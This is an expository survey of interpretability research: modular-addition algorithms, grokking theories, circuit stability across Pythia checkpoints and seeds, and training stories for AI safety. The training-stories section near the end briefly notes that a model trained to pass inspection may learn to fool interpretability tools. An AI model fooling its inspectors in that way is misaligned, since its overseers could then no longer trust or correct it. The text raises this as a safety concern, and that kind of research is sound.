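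The two networks therefore give the same answers with different patterns of confidence. Zhong and colleagues fitted both algorithms' formulas to the Pizza network's scores, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, but the Clock formula, which was the wrong one, still explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock algorithm might have taken that for a decent but noisy fit.

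### Switching between the algorithms

Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of normal and fixed attention to find out what determines whether training produces the Clock or the Pizza. Training produced the Pizza when attention was mostly fixed and the Clock when it was mostly normal. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to produce the Clock. Zhong and colleagues explain these results by what each part of a transformer does easily. Attention can multiply information about one number by information about the other, which the Clock requires. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU layers can compute, and widening the network strengthens those layers more than it strengthens attention.

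This experiment intervenes on training and shows that the task can't explain why a particular network learned the Clock rather than the Pizza, because both algorithms solve modular addition and can be learned from the same data. In these experiments, the difference came from the architecture.

Most of the networks weren't clean examples of either algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and for transformers with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

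The Pizza network also contained a possible leftover from earlier in training. Each of its three main circles had a companion that worked best on the input pairs the main circle handled badly. The main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy, and the companions alone reached 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early to make up for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay later shrank them until they were still visible but hardly mattered. They didn't test this, but anyone with checkpoints saved during training could.

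### One algorithm or several?

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by McCracken and colleagues, argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, it has to be 11, although neither remainder is enough alone.

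A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller divisors that could provide such exact clues. But each frequency still provides a rough clue by giving high scores to the right answer and several wrong ones. Only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. The Clock and the Pizza share this step but differ in how they combine a and b within a single frequency. The unified account and the measurements by Zhong and colleagues can therefore both be correct. Explaining why the network is unsure about 10 + 4 still requires the finer description.

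He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the frequencies combine in a two-layer network without attention. Each neuron uses one frequency to contribute to the score of each possible answer, and its contribution includes noise. With enough neurons at every frequency, most of the noise cancels. He and colleagues predict that when the network adds 3 and 7, the remaining noise produces two false peaks, at 3 + 3 = 6 and 7 + 7 = 14. Each is half as high above the background as the peak at 10, so the right answer still has the highest score. This calculation assumes that neurons square their inputs, whereas the trained network used ReLU. To justify the assumption, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. The network still got every answer right with squares or absolute values, but with cubes its accuracy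 fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

Researchers have also asked whether one account covers operations other than addition. A group is a set of things that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of reordering five cards. One reordering followed by another is again a reordering, and here the order usually matters. *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai and colleagues, proposed that networks represent each member of a group by a matrix R and multiply the matrices:

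R(a) × R(b) = R(a combined with b)

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case.

Wu and colleagues (2024) found both this account and one by Stander and colleagues (2023) incomplete. They tested explanations by the accuracy they could prove from them. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but takes no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to rely on regularities in the weights. If an explanation guarantees that the right answer leads by 2 points, but the part of the network it leaves out could change that lead by 3, the explanation can't be used to prove which answer scores highest.

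A bound is a stricter test than an average score on some prompts because it has to cover every input. A weak bound is harder to interpret, since the explanation may be incomplete or the estimates used to derive the bound may be too loose.

### Why the general solution replaces the memorised one

The reverse-engineered algorithm doesn't explain why, during grokking, training replaces a memorised solution that already gets every training example right.

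Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the general circuit needs smaller weights to be equally confident. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction error + α × ½ × sum of squared weights

where α sets the strength of the decay. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its prediction error by becoming more confident, and this requires larger weights. Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights with an overall size of 20 for a certain level of confidence and the general circuit needs only 10. The penalty grows with the square of the size, so it is four times as large for the memorising circuit. Training can then reduce the total by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other. The network still memorises first, because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

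The theory predicts a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient than generalising. This is because a memorising circuit has to store more with each new example, while a general circuit already handles it.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising needs larger weights as the data grow, and the general circuit doesn't | Compare networks trained on random answers with networks that rely almost entirely on trigonometry | Confirmed |
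| A network that has grokked goes back to memorising if its dataset shrinks below the critical size | Continue training on subsets of various sizes | Confirmed, with a sharp threshold |
| The strength of the weight decay doesn't change that outcome | Repeat with different strengths | Confirmed, with almost identical curves |
| Near the critical size, a network may end up with a mixture of both circuits | Train 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples | At least 6 clear cases |

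Varma and colleagues call the return to memorising "ungrokking". It is the most convincing of these results because nobody had reported it before and it would be odd on most other accounts. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. The third prediction is also surprising for a theory that depends on weight decay. It follows because weight decay must be present for training to favour the more efficient circuit, but its strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. The mixed cases are weaker evidence, since the theory allowed for them but did not require them.

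Ungrokking starts with a network that already has the general circuit, so it shows what keeps the circuit in place, which could differ from what produced it. The theory also relies on the observation that the general circuit forms slowly, and Varma and colleagues list the reason as an open question. They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because some networks grok without any weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself favours small weights, though less strongly than weight decay does, and that this has the same effect.

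Shrinking weights are not a reliable sign that a network is grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the weights shrank sharply while the test loss dropped. In a later experiment, He and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 75% of the pairs for P = 23, and most of the drop in test loss came while its weights were still growing. Weight decay took over only later and slowly pushed the accuracy towards 100%. The two setups differ in many ways, and a general circuit could still be the more efficient one while the total size of the weights grows.

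He and colleagues also found that their network first memorised pairs that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 7 and 7 + 3. While it did so, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero. The researchers describe the memorised solution as a distorted version of the trigonometric one, in which many frequencies grow at once. If that is right, "memorising" and "general" circuits may be less separate than the efficiency theory assumes.

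### Sparse networks and large margins

Merrill and colleagues (2023) describe grokking as a competition between a sparse and a dense part of the network. They studied sparse parity, in which the network is given a list of zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones in a few particular positions is odd, without being told which positions count. According to Varma and colleagues' summary, a small subnetwork was responsible for the correct answers on new inputs, and it grew as the network grokked. This fits the efficiency theory well, since a small circuit may also be an efficient one, but the growth is a correlation and doesn't show that the subnetwork wins because it is small.

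Neither theory explains why the general solution should consist of sines and cosines. Morwani and colleagues (2023) address this by proving that, among weights of a given overall size, the trigonometric solution achieves the largest margin on modular addition. The margin is how far the right answer's score is above the others.

Explanations based on margin maximisation and efficiency are similar, because both favour a clear answer from small weights. But the efficiency explanation compares two circuits that researchers already know about, while margin maximisation derives the form of the best solution. This makes it a stronger claim about origins in one respect, but it is weaker in another because proving that a solution is the best doesn't show that gradient descent will reach it. Morwani and colleagues also measured the size of the weights differently from ordinary weight decay.

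He and colleagues supply part of the missing link. At the start of training, when the weights are tiny, all the scores are close to zero and the ordinary loss is approximately

loss ≈ constant − total of (right answer's score − average score)

Early in training, gradient descent increases the margin over the average answer rather than over the closest competing answer. The approximation fails once the scores become large.

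### Where the frequencies come from

He and colleagues then followed individual frequencies through training. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, just as noise contains every pitch. Let s be a frequency's strength in the neuron's input weights, r its strength in the output weights, and D the angle by which the two are out of step. Early in training,

growth of s ≈ 2P × s × r × cos D

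growth of r ≈ P × s² × cos D

If s and r are both twice as large, both grow four times as fast, so a small initial lead quickly becomes a large one. An angle D of 60° halves the growth rate, and an angle above 90° makes the frequency shrink at first. But D also moves towards zero, and moves faster as the frequency gets stronger. Each frequency grows independently of the others in the same neuron, and the one that starts out strong with D near zero comes to dominate.

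In the experiments with 512 neurons, each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies possible for P = 23. Varying a frequency's starting strength and angle changed its strength after 10,000 steps as the theory predicted. So the frequency a neuron ends up with depends mostly on its random starting weights.

If some frequencies are stronger in the data than others, the data can determine the outcome instead of the starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a network that receives each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern. The network learns the frequencies one after another, beginning with those that are strongest in the pattern. He and colleagues represented each number by a list of zeros with a single 1. Such a list contains all frequencies equally, so the starting weights could determine the outcome.

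Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that He and colleagues' analysis assumes from the outset that frequencies are the right way to describe the weights. Researchers knew to use frequencies only because they had already reverse-engineered trained networks. A full explanation should derive the frequencies from the training data.

Their own derivation, published in October 2026, starts with a table for each value of a, which lists how often each b occurs together with each answer. If a is 3, the answer is always b + 3, so the table describes a shift by three places. Such tables determine the main terms of the gradient while the weights are small. All the shifts have the same special patterns, which a shift changes only by a constant factor. These patterns are the waves of the trigonometric algorithm:

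wave at position (n + 1) = constant × wave at position n

In the coordinates given by these waves, each frequency evolves independently during training. Wang, Yao and colleagues derive this without examining a trained network. They also apply the method to XOR and report that the frequencies it predicted appeared in experiments.

In this theory, weight decay acts as a threshold. A neuron survives if one of its frequencies takes off before the decay has worn it down, and otherwise it shrinks towards zero. The experiments agree with this, since most neurons faded and the few that grew each had one dominant frequency. In a test where 10% of the training answers were random, the strength of the decay had a large effect on what the network learned:

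| Weight decay | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| None | All the training answers, including the random ones, but almost nothing about new pairs |
| 0.0001 | The rule and the random answers |
| 0.0005 | The rule, while ignoring the random answers |
| 0.001 | Training failed |

The same tables explain why the loss falls faster on random answers than on correct ones at the start of training. With correct answers, each value of *a* occurs with every answer equally often, so a network that uses only *a* learns nothing about the answer. If the answers are random, some occur more than once for the same *a* by chance, and the network can lower its loss a little by predicting those.

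Both derivations cover two-layer networks without attention, early in training, with small weights. Neither explains how the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed came to use five frequencies, or why normal attention leads to the Clock algorithm.

### How far do results on toy tasks carry over?

Measures such as restricted loss don't always carry over to neighbouring tasks, even ones that seem likely to use the same circuit. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that restricted loss, which improves on the original loss for addition, was significantly worse than the original for subtraction, although subtraction looks like addition with one number negated. The subtraction network also depended on frequencies outside the main ones, so applying the measure without checking would have missed part of the mechanism.

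Language models pose a further problem for the efficiency theory. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter there too. They suggest that weight decay preserved in-context learning in the experiments by Singh and colleagues because in-context learning is a general solution and therefore efficient, but nobody has measured this. The sudden jump in grokking also depends on having one group of quickly learned, inefficient circuits and one group of slowly learned, efficient ones, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic. These probably differ widely in speed and efficiency, so their separate jumps might blur into a smooth curve.

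The methods are also hard to scale up. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work for one small network, and restricted loss can't be defined for a task until someone has found the circuit. Researchers have found similar waves in large language models that do arithmetic, but addition is only a tiny part of the text those models learned from, so their waves could have a different origin.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that solvable toy cases can provide intuition about how realistic networks learn. But they also expect a theory that works for realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and they accept this to keep the theory simple. If they are right, the theory that best explains how networks learn modular addition may not explain how language models learn.

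## Do circuits found in one language model hold across checkpoints, seeds and sizes?

After finding a circuit in one language model, a researcher can look for it at an earlier checkpoint, in a run with a different seed, or in a larger model of the same family, and each comparison rules out something different.

| Where the circuit appears again | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
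| Other checkpoints of the same run | An accident of when training stopped | Whether another run would have produced it |
| Runs with other seeds | Dependence on particular starting weights or data order | Whether the architecture or the data is responsible |
| Larger or smaller models | Dependence on one size | Whether it depends on data and design that the models share |

Repeating an analysis doesn't correct an error in its method. An ablation method that gives misleadingly small circuits will probably do so at every checkpoint. The readable features that Heap and colleagues found in random transformers should appear under every seed, since they exist before training begins.

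The number of runs matters too. If 45% of all possible runs lacked a circuit, it would still appear in five runs out of five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Fifty out of fifty is much stronger evidence, because it would have the same probability if only about 6% of runs lacked the circuit.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each model read 300 billion tokens and has 154 public checkpoints. There were four tasks:

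- choosing the right name, as in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much each connection mattered by replacing its activations with those from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with the names swapped. They then looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance.

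Once a model had learned a task, it rarely got worse at it, but the heads that performed the task changed. In the 160-million-weight model, one head in layer 4 began moving names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. A head in layer 5 that continued sequences, for example by raising the score of "12" after "11", lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head in layer 11 began to show more of it.

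To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model did the names task. As in GPT-2 small, some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to avoid it, and the last group produces the answer. For each of these steps, they calculated

share = effect of ablating the heads named in the explanation / effect of ablating all heads that could affect that step

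If ablating the named heads lowers the correct name's lead by 1.5 and ablating every head that could contribute lowers it by 2, the named heads' share of the effect is 75%. The shares in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights stayed fairly steady after the circuit formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer.

This is good evidence that the algorithm persists when important heads change their behaviour, because the shares could have collapsed when that happened. But the explanation was based on the model at the end of training, and the measurements started only once every type of head was in place. A rival algorithm would show up only as a lower share, and a share of 50% doesn't rule one out. The test also covered only the names task, and Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

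The circuits may be similar across sizes because all the Pythia models learned from the same dataset. But the 160-million-weight model's circuit, unlike those of the larger models, has no heads that specialise in detecting duplicate names. Heads that lower the score of a name already in the prompt work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they mostly push down the repeated name. Assuming that these heads have the same effect in both models would therefore lead to a wrong prediction about what happens when they are ablated.

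A cruder comparison looks only at which components two circuits share:

overlap = components in both circuits / components in either

Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 have an overlap of 15/25 = 0.6. By this measure, circuits in larger models changed less between checkpoints, but the pronoun circuit sometimes changed a lot even late in training. A low overlap therefore needn't mean the model switched algorithms.

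### How detailed should an explanation be?

Biderman and colleagues want theories to describe mechanisms at a level that doesn't vary. They conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is too specific, because that detail may differ at the next checkpoint. A statement such as "some heads detect the repeated name and others steer attention away from it" would still be true after the head in layer 4 stopped moving names.

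An explanation can also become too general. "The model gives the name that occurs once" holds at every checkpoint that can do the task, but it only restates the behaviour. A sensible aim is the most detailed description that holds for every model being compared, so the level of detail depends on which models a researcher includes. Duplicate-name heads belong in an explanation of the larger Pythia models but not in one that also covers the 160-million-weight model.

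Someone who wants to edit a particular model needs to know which of its heads perform the task now, and a description that holds for every model won't identify them.

Claims about a circuit's origin also differ in their level of detail. As with induction heads, the training data may explain why a model develops heads that move names but not why a particular head in layer 4 became one of them. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds choose to treat such details as noise, which is reasonable for a theory of how models learn the task.

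### How much attention heads vary between runs

Naming individual heads would be less of a problem if other seeds produced the same heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models with different seeds, using 50 runs for each two-, four- or eight-layer design and five for each version of GPT-2 small. For every head in one run, they searched the same layer of each other run for the head with the most similar attention pattern on 100 prompts.

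In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers varied most, and similarity there fell further in deeper models.

Some of the similarity comes from how it was measured. The method picks the best match from all the heads in a layer, which raises the score. Also, the first token can attend only to itself, so every pair of heads agrees there. If one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the current one, their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is 1/n. That is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty, although the heads follow the same two rules in both cases. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply with longer prompts and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but the shrinking effect of the first token may account for part of the fall.

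Training with AdamW, an optimiser with decoupled weight decay, made attention heads much more similar across seeds in the deeper models but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. A training choice that barely affects performance can therefore change how likely a circuit found in one run is to exist in another.

The shared list of numbers to which the heads add their results scored as more stable than the heads, though the two scores used different formulas and aren't directly comparable. The higher stability fits the finding that different heads can carry out the same algorithm. The study doesn't compare whole circuits, because attention patterns show only which words a head attends to, and two heads can copy different information from the same word.

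According to Biderman and colleagues, Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the heads most responsible for identifying the intended sense of an ambiguous word were in different layers under different seeds. There is less evidence for larger models. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference abstract, reports that 1.7-billion-weight models that differed in seed, data order or data subset gave different outputs, which became more alike during training. More similar outputs could come from either the same mechanism or different ones.

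### The same data, different rules

Sometimes the algorithm itself varies between runs. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared many copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same classification task. Every copy started from the same pretrained model, and the seed changed only the order of the data and the starting weights of a new output layer.

In one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A model that only checks whether the same words occur will accept both. This shortcut usually works on ordinary test sentences, so Juneja and colleagues used a separate test on which it fails. Some copies of the model mostly avoided the mistake, while others made it often.

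They then asked whether these copies were variants of one solution or separate solutions. To do this, they mixed the weights of two trained models, A and B, in different proportions:

mixed weights = α × weights of A + (1 − α) × weights of B

If the loss rises along the path from A to B, there is a barrier between them. For example, the one-weight loss (w² − 1)² is 0 at w = 1 and w = −1 but 1 at the halfway point, w = 0, so the two solutions lie in separate valleys, or basins.

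Models that used similar shortcuts could usually be mixed without much harm, while models that used different ones tended to have a barrier between them. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar but had its own shortcut, tending to accept any sentence that formed a grammatical unit of the other, such as "the dog barked" after "If the dog barked, the cat ran". The smaller group relied on which words the sentences shared, regardless of order.

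A barrier can also separate two networks that compute exactly the same thing but have their neurons in a different order. Juneja and colleagues tried to realign the neurons and found them already aligned, as one might expect of copies of the same pretrained model. They concede that they could have missed a better alignment.

The models that relied on shared words might simply have been slower to reach the better solution. Checkpoints helped to test this on a second task, recognising when two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. Some of the models with the shortcut moved towards the better group, but these had been close to the boundary. Those nearer the middle of their own group moved further into it as training continued, so they were not just slower, at least within an ordinary training run. They might still switch after vastly more training, as happens in grokking.

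As with the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition, the task can't explain why one copy relied on shared words and another on grammar. A complete explanation must also include the effect of the data order or the new output layer.

### What a population of models can reveal

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, varying the number of layers and heads, the weight decay and the seed. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. The researchers then looked for the internal structures that accompany each rule.

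| String | Equal numbers | Correct nesting | Starts with an opening bracket | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strings of this kind |
| `(()` | No | No | Yes | Strings of this kind |
| `))(` | No | No | No | Strings of this kind |
| `)(` | Yes | No | No | Never |
| `())(` | Yes | No | Yes | Never |

Every model classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but the models disagreed on strings of the last two kinds. Most applied one of the two rules. A third, smaller group accepted a string whenever it began with an opening bracket. These models must have learned more than this shortcut, which accepts half of the wrong training strings and so would be right only 75% of the time.

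Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a vestige that these models have learned to suppress, but only on familiar strings. Their evidence is indirect. The shortcut governed only models with one layer and no weight decay, and other models of this kind often passed through a similar phase during training. If their suggestion is right, a vestige can have no detectable effect on ordinary inputs and still determine how the model handles unfamiliar ones, so an ablation test that used only ordinary strings would miss it.

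Weight decay made one- and three-layer models more likely to count and two-layer models more likely to check the nesting. The claim that regularisation favours the simpler rule therefore explains little unless someone can say in advance which rule is simpler for a given architecture.

Some attention heads distinguished positions where the string had already broken the nesting rule from positions where it hadn't. Models that had such heads on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, but ablation showed that some types of these heads work against the rule. In another 79 models, which turned statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted use of the rule, but removing the pattern did not change the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences.

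A correlation across many seeds can therefore be reliable without identifying the mechanism. Ablation was also limited, because its effects on ordinary strings were only weakly correlated with its effects on unfamiliar ones. Researchers who want to know how a model will behave on new inputs have to run the ablation on such inputs too.

The random seed used to train a sparse autoencoder also affects which features it learns, even when the model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of the features in one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B also appeared under another seed. A feature may therefore disappear between two studies even though the model hasn't changed.

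### Two explanations of addition

Researchers also disagree about what pretrained language models do when they add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced the answers to a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. For 47 + 28, one neuron might favour answers between 70 and 80 and another might favour answers that end in 5, so together they favour 75. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

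Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for its size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm known from modular-addition networks. If the four circles had equal weight, an answer c to 47 + 28 would score

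cos(2π(75 − c)/2) + cos(2π(75 − c)/5) + cos(2π(75 − c)/10) + cos(2π(75 − c)/100)

The right answer, 75, scores 4, while 76 scores 1.1. The answer 85 scores 3.8 because it differs from 75 only on the slowest circle.

The two explanations conflict less than their titles suggest. Consider a neuron that computes

ReLU(cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) − 0.5)

This neuron takes as input a wave that repeats every 10, but is active only when the sum ends in 4, 5 or 6. It would be called a heuristic about the last digit by someone studying individual neurons, or part of a trigonometric calculation by someone studying how the model represents numbers. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so both descriptions may apply to the same models.

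The two accounts disagree about whether the neurons carry out one coordinated calculation or add up many partial clues. Kantamneni and Tegmark leave open exactly how the neurons turn the helices for a and b into the helix for the sum, which would settle the question. A good fit to sine waves isn't enough, because the wrong formula explained 75% of the variation in the modular-addition network's scores. The model's mistakes would be more informative. A bag of heuristics should fail more often on sums that few of its patterns cover, whereas a trigonometric calculation should tend to confuse answers that are close on most of the circles, such as 75 and 85.

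Nikankin and colleagues also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and found that heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training. This counts against the idea that the model first learned to add in some other way and developed the heuristics later. It doesn't count against the trigonometric explanation, since the helix might have been there just as early. If the helix appeared at these checkpoints before the heuristic neurons did, that would suggest that the neurons learned to use it as input.

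### Following features through training

Comparisons of this kind need a way to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint doesn't work well, because the autoencoders may differ even when the model hasn't changed. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) avoids this with a crosscoder, a single autoencoder trained on many checkpoints at once. It rebuilds the activations at checkpoint t as

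activations at t ≈ sum over features of (feature's activation × feature's direction at t)

A feature has one activation for each input, shared across checkpoints, but a separate direction at each checkpoint. The length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present there. If the lengths at four checkpoints are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, the feature formed mainly between the second and third.

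In Pythia models, this method showed that most features begin to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones tend to appear later. Before that point, the models mainly learn simple statistics of the text. The study also linked changes in features to the models' performance on tasks.

However, the crosscoder gives each feature only one activation per input, so it treats the feature as responding to the same inputs throughout training. If a feature's meaning changed gradually, it could look like one feature fading and another growing. The crosscoder is also a substitute for the model and is trained to be sparse, so it might describe the model inaccurately for the same reasons as a transcoder.

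Developmental interpretability, which Barez and colleagues list among six research orientations in the field, includes methods that don't require anyone to choose features first. One of them estimates the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the set of nearly as good weights shrinks as the standard gets stricter:

volume of nearby weights with loss within ε of the minimum ≈ constant × ε^λ

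For the one-weight loss w², the weights within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the range extends 0.01 either side of the minimum for w² and 0.1 for w⁴. A change in λ during training can show that the network is reorganising even when the loss looks smooth. Unlike restricted loss, λ can be measured without knowing the finished circuit, but it doesn't show what changed.

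A smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes. If a new skill lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 500, the average loss falls by only 0.004, which is easy to overlook. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) that found such hidden breakthroughs by splitting the loss by type of example. They also cite a study by Michaelov and colleagues (2025), in which models' predictions first resembled the overall frequencies of words, then those of pairs of words, then those of triples. The order was the same across sizes and architectures, including two designs that are not standard transformers. This is one of the more general findings about how language models learn, but it concerns their predictions, not the circuits behind them.

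### Which models can outsiders study?

All of this work depends on models whose developers have released more than the finished weights. In 2026 the main language models fall roughly into three groups:

| Models | Finished weights | Checkpoints from pretraining | Full training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OLMo, LLM360 | Public | Public | Public |
| GPT-2, Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Public | Generally not public | Not public |
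| Claude, Gemini, the models behind ChatGPT | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Researchers who want several seeds have fewer options. Bali and colleagues list versions of Pythia with nine seeds, five versions of BERT with checkpoints, five GPT-style runs at several sizes, and a set of three architectures with six seeds each. Most of these models are small because each extra seed requires another full training run. Experiments therefore rarely cover both many seeds and large models.

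Public checkpoints usually cover only pretraining, but companies train their models further before releasing them. Tigges and colleagues did not study that later training, so the stability they found may not extend to it.

Researchers can't observe how the names circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small formed during training, because OpenAI published the model's weights but not its checkpoints or training text. They can instead train new models of the same design on a public imitation of that text, as Bali and colleagues did.

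## Does a good explanation need an account of training?

GPT-2 small, like most of the models people use, has no public checkpoints from its training. If a good explanation has to include an account of training, explanations of these models will always be incomplete, including Wang and colleagues' explanation of the names circuit in GPT-2 small. Some researchers think an explanation that omits training leaves out the most important part. Others think an explanation only has to match the finished network, or that it only has to be useful.

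### The case for studying training

Biderman and colleagues want a science of AI to explain why training produces the behaviour it does. They propose three abilities as signs of progress, in order of difficulty:

- predicting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins
- intervening when a model in training is developing an unwanted property
- designing a training process that reliably produces properties chosen in advance

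Developers can already predict one property of a model, its final loss, with good accuracy. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to estimate the loss from the model's size and the amount of computation in training.

Design is much further off. Suppose a developer wants women to make up the same share of the engineers an image generator draws as they do of real engineers. Biderman and colleagues report that matching that share in the training data isn't enough, and that no current training method achieves the goal. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

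Biderman and colleagues treat all three abilities as necessary for understanding, but concede that someone could have them without understanding anything. For example, a person could predict the next run by fitting a curve to past ones, and find a training process that works by searching through enough settings.

Their argument is convincing about the field as a whole, but it doesn't show that every explanation in it needs an account of training. Biology would explain much less without the theory of evolution, yet a physiologist can explain how a heart valve works without mentioning it.

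Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour, in which interpretability is the biology of deep learning and a mathematical theory of training is its physics. Interpretability is still mostly qualitative and relies on human judgement. A mathematical theory would be more exact, but researchers couldn't use it to work out what a feature means. Each can help the other. For example, the discovery that networks do modular addition with sines and cosines gave theorists something precise to derive.

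A theory of training could also help people who care only about finished networks. Most circuit research assumes that a behaviour depends on a small set of components. Simon and colleagues hope that such a theory could show when this assumption holds, but they list the problem as open.

### Training stories

In 2021 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed the "training story", a format for arguing that a planned model will be safe. According to *Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"*, a reader's summary of his essay, a training story has two components. The training goal describes how the desired model should work internally and why it would be safe. The training rationale explains why training should produce that model. It covers the constraints that any trained model must meet, such as fitting the data, and the "nudges" that favour the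 desired model over others that meet those constraints.

The training goal describes the desired model, so it is a mechanism claim about a network that doesn't exist yet, and the rationale is an origin claim about that network. Hubinger's example is a classifier that recognises cats. The training goal is a network that uses human-like visual cues. The constraint is that it must label the training photographs correctly, though a network that relied only on fur texture might also do this. The nudge could be that human-like cues are the simplest ones that work. Researchers have since found that image classifiers use different cues from people, so the story was partly wrong. This counts in favour of the format, because a vaguer story could not have been shown to be wrong.

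*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories for SERI MATS*, written for a research training programme in 2022, applies the format to several proposals for safe AI. One proposal is to train AI systems in environments that reward cooperation and to inspect them with interpretability tools. There are loose arguments that such systems would behave cooperatively, but the proposal doesn't describe an internal algorithm that would make the cooperation robust, so the rationale has no definite mechanism whose origin it could explain.

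Before a model exists, a developer has to rely on expectations about training to predict whether it will be safe. But Hubinger warns that a rationale based only on which solutions training tends to favour has to be right before training begins, and provides no way to check what the model learned. Checking that requires inspecting the network. If developers also train the model to pass inspection, it may learn to fool the inspection tools, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

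### Matching the finished network

Saphra accepts that some claims need no evidence from training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and define the goal of the whole field without mentioning training. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the model's activations, over a given range of inputs.

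The two small XOR networks illustrate the difference. When both inputs are 1, the neurons of the OR/AND network output 2 and 1, while both neurons of the difference network output 0. Both networks give the same final answer, so a description of either is behaviourally faithful to both, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the network it describes. Researchers can show this without a training checkpoint.

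Matching activations is still not quite enough. The lookup table that a cross-layer transcoder learned in place of a two-step network seems to meet the definition, although it leaves out one of the steps. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation must also match the model's causal structure at every stage. Ablation shows that the lookup table fails this stricter requirement. Researchers have to intervene on the network to test it, but they can do so after training.

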